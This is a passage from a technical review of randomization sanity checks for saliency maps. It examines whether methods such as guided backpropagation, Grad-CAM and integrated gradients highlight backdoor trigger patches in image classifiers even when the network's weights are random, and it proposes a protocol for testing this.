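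Later papers measured how similar the maps remain after randomization. *Playing the network backward* (2026) fully randomized a VGG-16 and tested a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases. The maps before and after had an absolute rank correlation of 0.34 and a histogram correlation of 0.46. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three fully connected layers of a VGG-16. For the method it lists as "saliency", presumably the plain gradient, the maps before and after had similarities of 0.19, 0.42 and 0.35 on three measures. Even when a method passes the test, its maps can therefore still somewhat resemble the originals while the convolutional layers are intact.

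A method's result on one network doesn't always hold on another. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, repeated the test on three networks that locate and label objects in photographs. They graded the change in each map by eye, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation's special rule never applies and the method behaves like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the randomized network produced checkerboard patterns, which raised SSIM even though the pattern had shifted across the image. Researchers studying backdoors should therefore run the test on the architecture that contains the backdoor rather than rely on a published verdict about the method.

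A program that filled each map with fresh random numbers would easily pass the test, but its maps would explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient. Some papers draw stronger conclusions from the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) applies the cascade to its own network, whose maps come directly from the network's calculations. The correlation with the original map dropped below 0.5 once the output layer was random and then levelled off. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The drop shows that the maps depend on the output layer, but a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

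### The resemblance to an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps of three photographs with the output of an edge detector. Measured by SSIM, the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to that output. These are also the methods whose maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied a photograph by its edge map, which blacks out everything except the edges, and computed the saliency maps again. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like those of the full photograph.

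A saliency map that looks like an edge detector's output can still be correct, since a network may really classify birds by their outlines. Randomizing the weights rules out this defence for guided backpropagation, because its maps still show the outlines when the network no longer classifies anything. They would probably still show the borders of a pasted square too.

### Good overlap from methods that fail

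The methods that failed this test did well when Lin and colleagues scored maps by their overlap with the trigger. Averaging the published IoU scores across all 36 backdoored models gives this comparison:

| Method | Average IoU with the trigger | When the weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | map barely changes |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | map barely changes |
| Gradient | 0.44 | map changes |
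| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | map changes |

Grad-CAM had a lower IoU than guided backpropagation on 31 of the 36 models and a lower IoU than Guided Grad-CAM on 34. The ranking varied by network. On AlexNet, the gradient had the highest average IoU at 0.53, compared with 0.42 for each of the two guided methods.

The two methods that respond least to the model have the highest overlap with the trigger in this table, which would be very odd if overlap measured faithfulness to the model. A simpler explanation is that both methods draw crisp edges, and a map that outlines the square scores well. The evidence for this is still indirect, because Adebayo and colleagues used different networks and no triggers. Nobody has shown that guided backpropagation would reach an IoU of 0.49 on copies of Lin and colleagues' models with randomized weights.

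Grad-CAM's last place shouldn't count heavily against it either. Lin and colleagues attribute its low overlap to the coarse grid of its map. VGG-16's cells cover 16×16 pixels and the trigger is a 20×20 square in the corner, so a map made of whole cells scores best when it marks only the corner cell, for an IoU of 256/400, or 0.64. ResNet-50's cells cover 32×32 pixels, which lowers the best possible IoU to 400/1,024, or 0.39. Enlarging the grid smoothly shifts these limits somewhat, but guided backpropagation's 0.50 on that ResNet-50 model would still be hard for Grad-CAM to reach, however faithful it was.

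The recovering rate penalizes an oversized region much less than the IoU does. On this measure, Grad-CAM beat guided backpropagation on at least 10 of the 12 ResNet-50 models. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, it often failed because it marked only a small area inside the trigger and left enough of the square to cause the wrong answer. Grad-CAM's low overlap therefore comes partly from its resolution and partly from real misses, and the IoU doesn't separate the two.

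### Running the test on a triggered image

No study on arXiv seems to have run the randomization test on triggered images. The closest is probably *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025), which covers triggered images and random weights in separate experiments. Zheng, Sang and Xu report that guided backpropagation maps correctly highlight the backdoor in ResNet-18 networks with four kinds of backdoor. They also drew the same kind of map for ordinary photographs on a VGG-16 with random weights, and these maps looked much like the photographs.

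If the map of a random network reproduces the photograph, it should reproduce a trigger patch too. Whether the patch is among the highest-scored pixels may depend on its colour. Networks usually receive pixel values with the average subtracted, so a white square has large values and a mid-grey one has values near zero. A grey trigger could therefore be clearly visible in the map and still have low trigger recall. This prediction could be checked in an afternoon with an existing backdoored model.

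The test itself needs only small changes:

1. Choose triggered images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class. Draw their maps and compute trigger recall. Write down every setting, including $k$ and whether the scores are signed or absolute.
2. Choose the output to explain, normally the target class's score before the softmax (the step that converts scores to probabilities), and keep it for every network.
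3. Give all layers of the backdoored model new random parameters, including biases and batch-norm variables. Leave the images and the saliency method exactly as they were.
4. Draw the maps again. Compute trigger recall with the same mask and the same $k$, along with at least one measure of whole-map similarity.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random parameters, and report the average recall and its spread across the draws.

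The choice of output matters because Yang and colleagues found that explaining a different output gives a different map. Explaining the target class's score in both networks ensures that only the weights change, even though that score no longer means anything once the output layer is random. An easy mistake is to explain whichever class each network predicts. The backdoored model predicts the target class and the random network predicts an arbitrary one, so the two maps would differ in the output explained as well as in the weights.

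The distribution of the random weights can matter. Adebayo and colleagues found no difference between Gaussian and uniform weights. Zheng and colleagues measured a much weaker resemblance between the maps and the input image when they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 than when they used Gaussian weights. The architecture's usual starting distribution seems a sensible default, with a second distribution as a check.

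Trigger recall is essential here because a small patch hardly affects a score computed over the whole map. Suppose the pixels of a 20×20 trigger on a 224×224 image have the highest scores in the backdoored model's map and the lowest in the random network's map, and the maps otherwise agree. Trigger recall at $k = 0.8\%$ drops from 100% to zero, but the rank correlation between the maps is still 0.95. If instead both maps rank the trigger highest and are unrelated everywhere else, the rank correlation is only about 0.02. The method would then comfortably pass a test based on rank correlation, even though it still highlights the trigger on a random network.

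A single random network isn't enough, particularly for maps that either hit the trigger or miss it entirely. If such a map hits the trigger in 10% of draws, the standard error of its average is about 9 percentage points over ten draws and 3 over a hundred. Using more images doesn't replace more draws, since all the images share the quirks of the same random weights. LIME may need especially many draws. If the trigger square forms its own superpixel, it does so on every network, so recall is either near zero or near 100%, depending on where that superpixel ranks. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither LIME nor occlusion.

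Some random networks pass almost no signal, so their maps are zero nearly everywhere. Which pixels count as the top 0.8% of such a map depends on how the software sorts equal values. Jeanneret and colleagues had this problem with maps from another model, where sorting favoured the top left corner, and they added a little random noise to break the ties. Without the noise, an empty map could get 100% recall for a trigger in the top left corner and zero for one in the bottom right.

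Suppose trigger recall is 60% on the backdoored model at $k = 0.8\%$. If it averages 1% across the random networks, which is about chance level, the highlight depended on learned weights. If it averages 55%, the method would have highlighted this patch on almost any network, so the original 60% is almost no evidence about the backdoor. An average of 25% would mean that the method tends to highlight the patch even without learned weights, and that the learned weights add to the effect. The 35-point difference only roughly measures their contribution, because recall has a ceiling and the two effects may not be additive.

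These readings apply to fully randomized networks. Partway through a cascade, a map can highlight the trigger because part of the backdoor is still in the network. For example, randomizing the output layer leaves intact any neurons in the last convolutional layer that respond only to the trigger, like those that Gu and colleagues found. Grad-CAM would then give these neurons' activation grids random weights. If one such grid dominated the map, the trigger would light up whenever that grid's weight was positive, which would happen in about half of the random draws. The cascade can help to locate the layers behind a highlight, but only its last step tests whether the method marks the patch when the network has learned nothing.

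Even then, randomization doesn't separate the weights that implement the backdoor from those that training would have produced anyway. Trigger recall could drop from 60% to 1% in a network with no backdoor, such as Gu and colleagues' clean traffic-sign network, which also responded to the yellow square.

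## Why some methods mark a patch whatever the weights

A saliency map depends on the image as well as on the network. The pixel values determine which of the network's units are active, and some methods also multiply the scores by the pixel values. Randomizing the weights removes neither influence, so a map can still mark a patch that the network hasn't learned to recognize. One can work this out by hand for a network with a single filter.

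### One filter by hand

Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over a greyscale image, applies ReLU, and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 if it isn't. Away from the image's edge, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

The pixel's own value doesn't appear in the formula. The gradient depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active, and nine on-off units have only 512 combinations. In a uniform region, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At a border, the combination changes and the gradient usually changes with it, so the maps of such a network resemble the output of an edge detector.

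In a one-dimensional version, a row of pixels with value 0.2 contains a ten-pixel patch with value 1.0. The unit at position $i$ computes $-x_{i-1} + 1.5x_{i+1}$. Pixel $j$ therefore feeds the unit on its left with weight 1.5 and the unit on its right with weight −1, so its gradient is $1.5a_{j-1} - a_{j+1}$. Only the two units at the patch's right border are inactive, because they compute $-1 + 0.3 = -0.7$.

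| Position | Pixel value | Unit's output after ReLU | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Last background pixel before the patch | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| First patch pixel | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inside the patch | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second-last patch pixel | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Last patch pixel | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
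| First background pixel after the patch | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Second background pixel after the patch | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The gradient is 0.5 everywhere except at the right border, so it marks only one end of the patch. Gradient times input marks the whole patch. If the row has 100 pixels, the ten highest scores fall on the ten patch pixels, so trigger recall is 100%, compared with 10% by chance. The weights −1 and 1.5 could have been drawn at random. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give the same map here because the network has no biases, so fading the image towards black shrinks every unit's output without changing which units are active.

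The result depends on the patch being bright. Gradient times input gives a patch with value 0.02 a score of only 0.01, and the highest scores fall on the two background pixels just before the patch.

The result also depends on how one prepares the image. Suppose one subtracts 0.5 from every pixel, much as image classifiers usually subtract an average. The background becomes −0.3 and the patch 0.5, so the units on the background are inactive and those inside the patch are active. The plain gradient is then zero on most of the background and at least 0.5 throughout the patch. If the signs of both weights are reversed, the gradient is non-zero on the background and zero on most of the patch. Whether a plain gradient marks the inside of a flat patch can thus depend on which random weights are drawn.

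### When the output weights are random too

The shared gradient in uniform regions depends on the one-filter network adding up its units with equal weight. A classifier's output layer normally gives each unit its own weight, positive or negative. If those weights are random, neighbouring pixels get unrelated gradients even where the image is uniform.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analyse a network with a convolutional layer with ReLU, followed by a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. They show that the gradient map is approximately random noise when there are enough filters and the image is much larger than a filter. This fits the gradient's good result in the randomization test. Adebayo and colleagues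 only suggest that their own one-layer argument might carry over to deeper networks.

Gradient times input still shows the image's structure even if the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors in place of gradients, and the image's structure dominated the result, especially for images whose pixels are mostly zero, such as handwritten digits.

The effect could be large for a trigger. Suppose a 20×20 patch with value 1.0 sits on a uniform 224×224 background with value 0.2, and every pixel has an independent, normally distributed gradient. If pixels are ranked by the absolute value of input times gradient, the top 0.8% would contain about 56% of the trigger, seventy times the chance level. With a background of 0.5, they would still contain about 17%. Real photographs have other bright pixels that compete with the patch, so these figures illustrate the mechanism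 and don't predict the result of any particular experiment.

### Guided backpropagation copies the picture

Nie and colleagues' main result is that guided backpropagation on the same random network approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain.

To see why, take one small window $y$ of the image, the size of a filter. A filter $w$ is active there if its dot product with $y$ is positive. Random filters point in all directions, and the active ones are those that point to the same side as $y$. Their sideways components cancel on average, which leaves a vector along $y$:

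$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\cdot\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights and $\lVert y\rVert$ is the length of the vector $y$. Each window therefore contributes a scaled copy of itself, and the overlapping copies reconstruct the image. With the ordinary gradient, positive and negative output weights are equally likely, so the copies cancel. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, so only positive multipliers remain and the copies add up.

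The number of filters needed grows with the size of the window. For 3×3×3 filters, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand at most are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters of size 7×7×3 produced a recognizable picture of a tabby cat. A random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise, because each unit's window was the entire image. When they shrank the image to 64×64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, the result was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

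The last step of the proof assumes that every window has the same length $\lVert y\rVert$, and a trigger can break this assumption. Dividing by $\lVert y\rVert$ cancels the brightness of any uniform window, so a flat white region and a flat dark one get the same score. For the row of pixels above, using three-pixel windows and without subtracting an average, the formula without this assumption gives 1.73 both on the background and deep inside the patch. The outermost patch pixel at each end gets 2.24, the next one in gets 1.85, and the background pixel that touches the patch gets 0.91. The copy therefore emphasizes the patch's outline more than its brightness. With an average subtracted, a flat region's score depends only on whether its value is above or below zero, and a grey region at exactly zero gets no score.

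Nie and colleagues extend the argument to deep random networks and to max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small area. The extension uses further approximations, but guided backpropagation maps from a VGG-16 with random weights did reproduce the input's fine detail.

The theorem doesn't hold for trained weights, so the explanation for them is less formal. Trained first-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so windows without edges are missing from the copy, and later convolutional layers remove more of the picture. Nie and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16 by mixing trained and random layers. The map hardly changed when only the fully connected layers were random, but a random first convolutional layer made it blurry. They also compared the maps with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it. The two looked similar,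 but guided backpropagation left out some of the background.

So training does affect guided backpropagation, by determining which parts of the picture remain in the map. This qualifies the finding that the method's maps barely change at any stage of the randomization cascade. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers became random. The bug doesn't fully explain the method's failure, because Sixt and colleagues' own guided backpropagation maps stayed the same after they randomized the last layer, and Nie and colleagues' maps of fully random networks still showed the cat. For a triggered image, the map of a fully random network might look different from the original and still show the outline of the patch.

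Zheng and colleagues object that such theories only describe known behaviour and can't predict anything new. They interpret the maps as showing the input information that the network uses in its decision, not as scores for the pixels. On this reading, a visible trigger means that the pattern reached the output. In a random network, nearly the whole picture reaches the output.

### Rules that lose the later layers

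Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that replace the gradient's rule for passing values backwards. Sixt and colleagues analyse a large group of them. Their main theorem concerns the $z^+$ rule, which appears in Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods start with the class score and divide it among the units of each layer in turn, down to the pixels. Under the $z^+$ rule, input $j$ of unit $i$ receives the share

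$$\frac{[w_{ij}h_j]^+}{\sum_k [w_{ik}h_k]^+}$$

where $h_j$ is the input's activation and $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Negative contributions get nothing, so every layer multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries.

Repeated multiplication by such matrices acts like repeated averaging. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its score to the unit directly below and one third to the other. One class starts with all its score on the left unit, and another with all of it on the right. After one layer, their scores are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five layers, they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the maps for the two classes are practically the same.

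The theorem generalizes this to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size that converges to a limit. The limit must have no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product of the matrices then approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. People rescale saliency maps before viewing them, so the later layers can at most flip the sign of the whole map.

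Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how far this process goes in practice. They passed pairs of random vectors backwards from the output by each method's rule and compared their final directions. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified rules brought the vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. On a network with only six layers, the median similarity under the $z^+$ rule was within a millionth of 1. The plain gradient and gradient times input don't have this problem.

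DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference image, was the only modified rule that avoided this convergence. It keeps positive and negative contributions and lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's vectors converged too, which is good evidence that negative values preserve the influence of later layers. The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because the extra ReLU makes its backward pass non-linear. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' theory for that method.

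Losing information from the later layers is a serious defect in a map of a backdoor, because under the $z^+$ rule, late neurons such as the trigger-only ones in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network would have little influence on the pixel scores. The rule, like guided backpropagation, is also insensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues got almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from one photograph. They suggest that few people noticed the problem because the usual test images contain only one object. The defect matters for a triggered image because it contains two things that could explain the output.

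Using different propagation rules in different layers partly solves the problem. One version of relevance propagation uses gradient times input in the fully connected layers and a modified rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, this let the later layers make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker, but not change which details appeared within them. Such a map might be brighter around a trigger because of the backdoor and still show the patch's outline because of the image.

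### Grad-CAM and occlusion

Sixt and colleagues note that Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME also avoid the convergence problem, because they either use the true gradient or treat the network as a black box. But they still depend on the image in ways that can favour a patch, as the one-filter network shows.

Grad-CAM weights each grid of activations by its average gradient. The one-filter network has a single grid, and the gradient of the sum with respect to each unit is 1, so the map is the column of unit outputs in the table. Nine of its ten highest values lie in the patch. If the output weight were −1, every value would be negative or zero and the map would be blank. Random weights thus change Grad-CAM's map drastically, but the activations still depend on the picture.

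In a larger random network, Grad-CAM adds many activation grids, each with a random sign. Activations tend to be large where input values are large, so the cell over a very bright trigger would often get an extreme total. Grad-CAM would show the trigger when that total was positive, in roughly half the random draws of the weights, and hide it when the total was negative. This is inferred from the formula rather than measured.

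Occlusion can mark the patch on the same network. Covering the ten patch pixels with zeros lowers the sum by 6.0, compared with 0.6 for ten background pixels. As with Grad-CAM, a random output weight could reverse the sign. But unlike guided backpropagation, occlusion directly measures changes in the network's output. If covering the trigger doesn't change the class score, the trigger's occlusion score is zero, however conspicuous the patch is.

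The filler colour makes the scores depend partly on the image again. A trigger of the same colour always scores zero, even if the backdoor depends on it entirely, because covering it changes nothing. Covering part of a photograph also produces an unnatural picture, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this as a hidden choice behind implausible explanations from occlusion and LIME.

### Triggers that invite a false highlight

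Several properties of a trigger patch should make it stand out in a saliency map even when the model has no backdoor. Most of these effects are predicted from the methods' formulas rather than measured.

**Sharp borders** should stand out in guided backpropagation maps, and in plain gradient maps when the network pools its units as the one-filter network does. The evidence is strongest for guided backpropagation, since Nie and colleagues' random networks reproduced ordinary photographs. Blurring the border, as Casper and colleagues did, should weaken this effect. Placing a trigger in the corner can also affect the map, because pixels at the edge of the image feed fewer units and their gradients can therefore differ from those of other pixels, even on a blank image.

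**Distance from the baseline** affects the scores from gradient times input and integrated gradients. For these methods, a "bright" patch is one whose pixel values are far from the baseline, the value treated as no input, which is usually zero after any subtraction in preprocessing. A black trigger can therefore stand out if preprocessing turns black pixels into strongly negative numbers. With integrated gradients, one can change the baseline while keeping the network and image fixed. If the highlight largely disappears when the baseline matches the trigger's colour, that is little evidence about the backdoor, because the formula gives pixels that equal the baseline a score of zero on every network.

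The difference in colour between the patch and the filler should affect occlusion, LIME and feature ablation in the same way. When the difference is greater, replacing the patch with filler changes the input more, which tends to move a random network's score further.

Trigger size has opposite effects on outlines and filled areas. A square trigger in the corner borders the photograph on only two sides. A strip two pixels wide along the inside of those sides contains 76 of the 400 pixels in a 20×20 trigger, or 19%, but only 236 of the 3,600 pixels in a 60×60 trigger, or 7%. If a map marked just that strip, its trigger recall would be about 24 times the chance level for the small square and slightly below chance for the large one. Border tracing is therefore easier to mistake for a good result when the trigger is small. A larger patch doesn't reduce this risk for methods that respond to brightness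 or to covering, because gradient times input can fill a flat patch of any size, and covering a larger patch changes more of the input.

For large squares on VGG-16, Lin and colleagues saw gradient maps that marked only the edges. This is the closest observation on real triggers, and it fits the one-filter derivation for a uniform patch. But on ResNet-50 and AlexNet, the detected region covered the trigger in the corner. The image alone can't explain that difference, so the architecture or the learned weights must contribute. VGG-16's low recovering rates for large squares in the corner also suggest that the network used more of the square than the map marked. Gradient maps of the same triggered images on randomized copies of the three networks would show whether VGG-16's maps mark those edges even without learned weights.

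## When a randomized-weight comparison misleads

A saliency method can depend on the model even if its map still marks the trigger after all of the network's weights are replaced with random ones. Maps that change completely don't guarantee that the method is good, either. Critics of the randomization test have mostly worked with ordinary images, and some of their objections apply much better to a trigger patch than others do.

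### A random network can depend on the patch

A random network still computes something from its input. The simplest one is a weighted sum of all pixels with independent random weights. In the earlier example, a 20×20 patch with value 1.0 sits on a uniform 224×224 background with value 0.2. Setting the patch to zero typically changes the output five times as much as zeroing a background square of the same size. The patch covers 0.8% of the image but accounts for about 17% of the output's variance across random draws of the weights. Gradient times input gives each pixel's exact contribution to a weighted sum, so its map correctly assigns high scores to much of the patch.

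Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise this problem for the images that Adebayo and colleagues used. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network represents the digit well, its map and the trained network's map could both reasonably highlight the digit. The maps would then match without either being wrong. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

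They put the argument in causal terms. The task influences both the images in the test and the trained network, so it confounds the network's effect on the map. To remove the confounding, they average over the tasks $t$ that an image $x$ could have come from:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $E(x; M)$ is the saliency map of $x$ on network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test covers only the natural task, which is one term of the sum.

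Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network should use different features from a random one. In the first task, a network learned to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Its guided backpropagation map of an intact digit clearly differed from a random network's map. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both networks were 99% accurate. In the example maps, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the object the network had to name.

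The last task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. A ResNet-18 learned to name only the object from one group of five classes, with about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a ResNet-18 with random weights covered both photographs.

The evidence is example maps judged by eye, but it's enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to the model. A triggered image resembles the pairs because it also contains two things that could determine the output. But a network that never has to classify the baboon can learn to discard it in its early layers, whereas a backdoored network has to recognize ordinary objects whenever the trigger is absent. Guided backpropagation might therefore separate a trigger from the rest of the picture less well than it separated the pairs.

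The average over tasks also isn't the relevant measure for someone checking a highlighted trigger, who has one network and one task. If the maps from the trained and randomized weights match for that network, it doesn't help that they would have differed for a network trained to spot missing halves.

If a saliency method highlights the trigger on a random network, we still can't tell whether the method is good. But the random network has no backdoor, so the same highlight on a suspect model isn't evidence of one, whether or not the random network's map is correct.

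One can test whether the map is correct by covering the trigger in the random network's input with a neutral colour and comparing the change in the explained score with the changes from covering other squares of equal size. If covering the trigger changes the score unusually far, the map marks it correctly. If covering it has no more effect than covering the other squares, the method marks it for some other reason. Repeating the test with a second colour helps in case the trigger matches the first. The test is circular for occlusion, which computes its map in the same way.

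### Absolute values, shared zeros and the input multiplier

The way researchers compare two maps can also determine the result. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, whose full title repeats the workshop paper's. They examined integrated gradients on MNIST and traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis.

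One choice was to rank the scores by absolute value. The other was to include black pixels. With a black baseline, these always score zero, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation works out to about

$$\rho = \frac{3z}{1 + z + z^2}$$

This is 0.86 when half of the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, although the maps have nothing else in common.

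Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits using only the non-black pixels. The correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to multiplying by pixel values, because two maps made by multiplying the same digit by unrelated random numbers had an average correlation of 0.42. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero even when they included the black pixels.

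Shared zeros are a smaller problem for photographs, which usually have few pixels equal to the baseline. Shared zeros also don't inflate trigger recall in the same way, because recall depends only on the top of the ranking. Signs affect recall, but less than they affect the correlation. In the earlier example of a bright patch with random gradients, ranking gradient times input by signed instead of absolute score gives half of the trigger's pixels negative scores. This lowers trigger recall at $k = 0.8\%$ from about 56% to about 31%, which is still almost forty times the chance level. The signed correlation between two such maps would be about zero, so a method could pass the test on signed scores and still highlight a bright trigger on a random network.

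Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of the integrated gradients scores approached zero as they randomized the network. Stretching a heatmap to the full colour range hides this change, and trigger recall doesn't measure it. Reporting the raw sum would show it, but the sum also depends on the size of the random weights, so a small sum is hard to interpret.

The multiplier's effect is easier to isolate, because one can leave it out. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) did this for integrated gradients on an Inception network in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. Without the factor $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, the maps looked random from the third layer of the cascade onward, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the full version. Spearman's correlation fell close to zero after the first step for both versions, so it didn't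 reveal the multiplier's effect.

On a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, however, integrated gradients changed when the weights were randomized, with or without the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to summing the scores over the numbers that represent each word, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. This supports Yona and Greenfeld's point that a method's result depends on the task and the model.

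Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier. If trigger recall on random networks is high with the multiplier and near chance without it, the patch's distance from the baseline probably explains the highlight. However, without the multiplier, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. The comparison also doesn't help with guided backpropagation, which has no such multiplier.

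### Noisy maps and leftover features

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found on three ImageNet networks that the randomization test and occlusion tests can rank the same methods very differently. In their occlusion test, they blurred the 30 highest-scored regions of each image one at a time and measured how quickly the prediction weakened. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But when they randomized the networks from the top layer down, guided backpropagation did worse than those three.

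Noise is part of their explanation. If two maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the second factor of SSIM shrinks to

$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

which is close to zero unless the maps are almost flat. Random noise therefore gets a nearly perfect result, and the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise. A large drop in similarity can mean that a method responds to the model or merely that its maps are noisy.

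Trigger recall largely avoids this problem. A map of pure noise recovers the trigger at chance level on the backdoored model too, so it can't produce a drop from 60% to 1%. But Kokhlikyan and colleagues suspect that randomization makes the network's function less smooth. If so, the randomized network may have noisier gradients than the trained one. A method could then fail to highlight the trigger because of the noise, even though it would mark the same patch on any smoother network, with or without a backdoor.

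A top-down cascade leaves the lower layers intact until it reaches them. Suppose $\phi$ is the intact lower part of the network and $g$ is the random part on top, so the output is $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever $g$ computes, so a faithful map should leave that pixel blank before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept a VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomized everything above it. The relevance maps still marked the outline of a fish and a person's facial features, and still gave little weight to grass or the surface of a lake.

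In networks such as ResNets, skip connections also preserve information by passing a layer's input around it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the map barely changed. The new class scores remained clearly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much.

Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence when the layer above becomes random. Consider one unit in that layer, with normally distributed weights centred on zero. It receives $n_L$ strong inputs, each at least $K$ times as large as any of its $n_S$ weak inputs. If the strong inputs contribute a positive total, the probability that the weak ones contribute more is at most

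$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

This is 3% when five inputs are ten times as strong as five others, and 25% when there are 500 weak inputs instead of five.

Units that respond only to the trigger could be such strong inputs, which is another reason to compare a highlighted trigger against fully randomized networks. Even full randomization leaves the skip connections in place, and these could help carry a bright patch through a random ResNet, so covering the trigger in the random network's input is still a useful check.

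The occlusion test isn't a perfect standard either. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that it creates implausible images. They also left edge detectors out of their comparison, and one might do well on networks that rely on outlines. They agree that a map should respond to changes in the weights and object only to ranking methods by how much their maps change. In their view, the similarity score can show whether randomization has an effect, but can't distinguish between two methods that both pass.

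### Two repaired versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues propose two changes to the test, both also presented in their 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*.

The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomization test"), reduces noise before comparing the maps. It adds small random noise $\eta_i$ to the image $N$ times, averages the resulting maps for each network, and compares the averages:

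$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x+\eta_i; f),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x+\eta_i; \hat{f})\right)$$

Here $f$ is the trained network, $\hat{f}$ is the randomized one, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure, in this case SSIM. Results changed little beyond $N = 50$.

Smoothing raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods considerably but barely affected guided backpropagation. This fits Binder and colleagues' claim that noise had made the gradient look better than it should. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that smoothing removes accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

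The second version, Efficient MPRT, does without a similarity measure. It sorts the scores of a map into $B$ bins, 100 in the experiments, and computes the entropy of the histogram:

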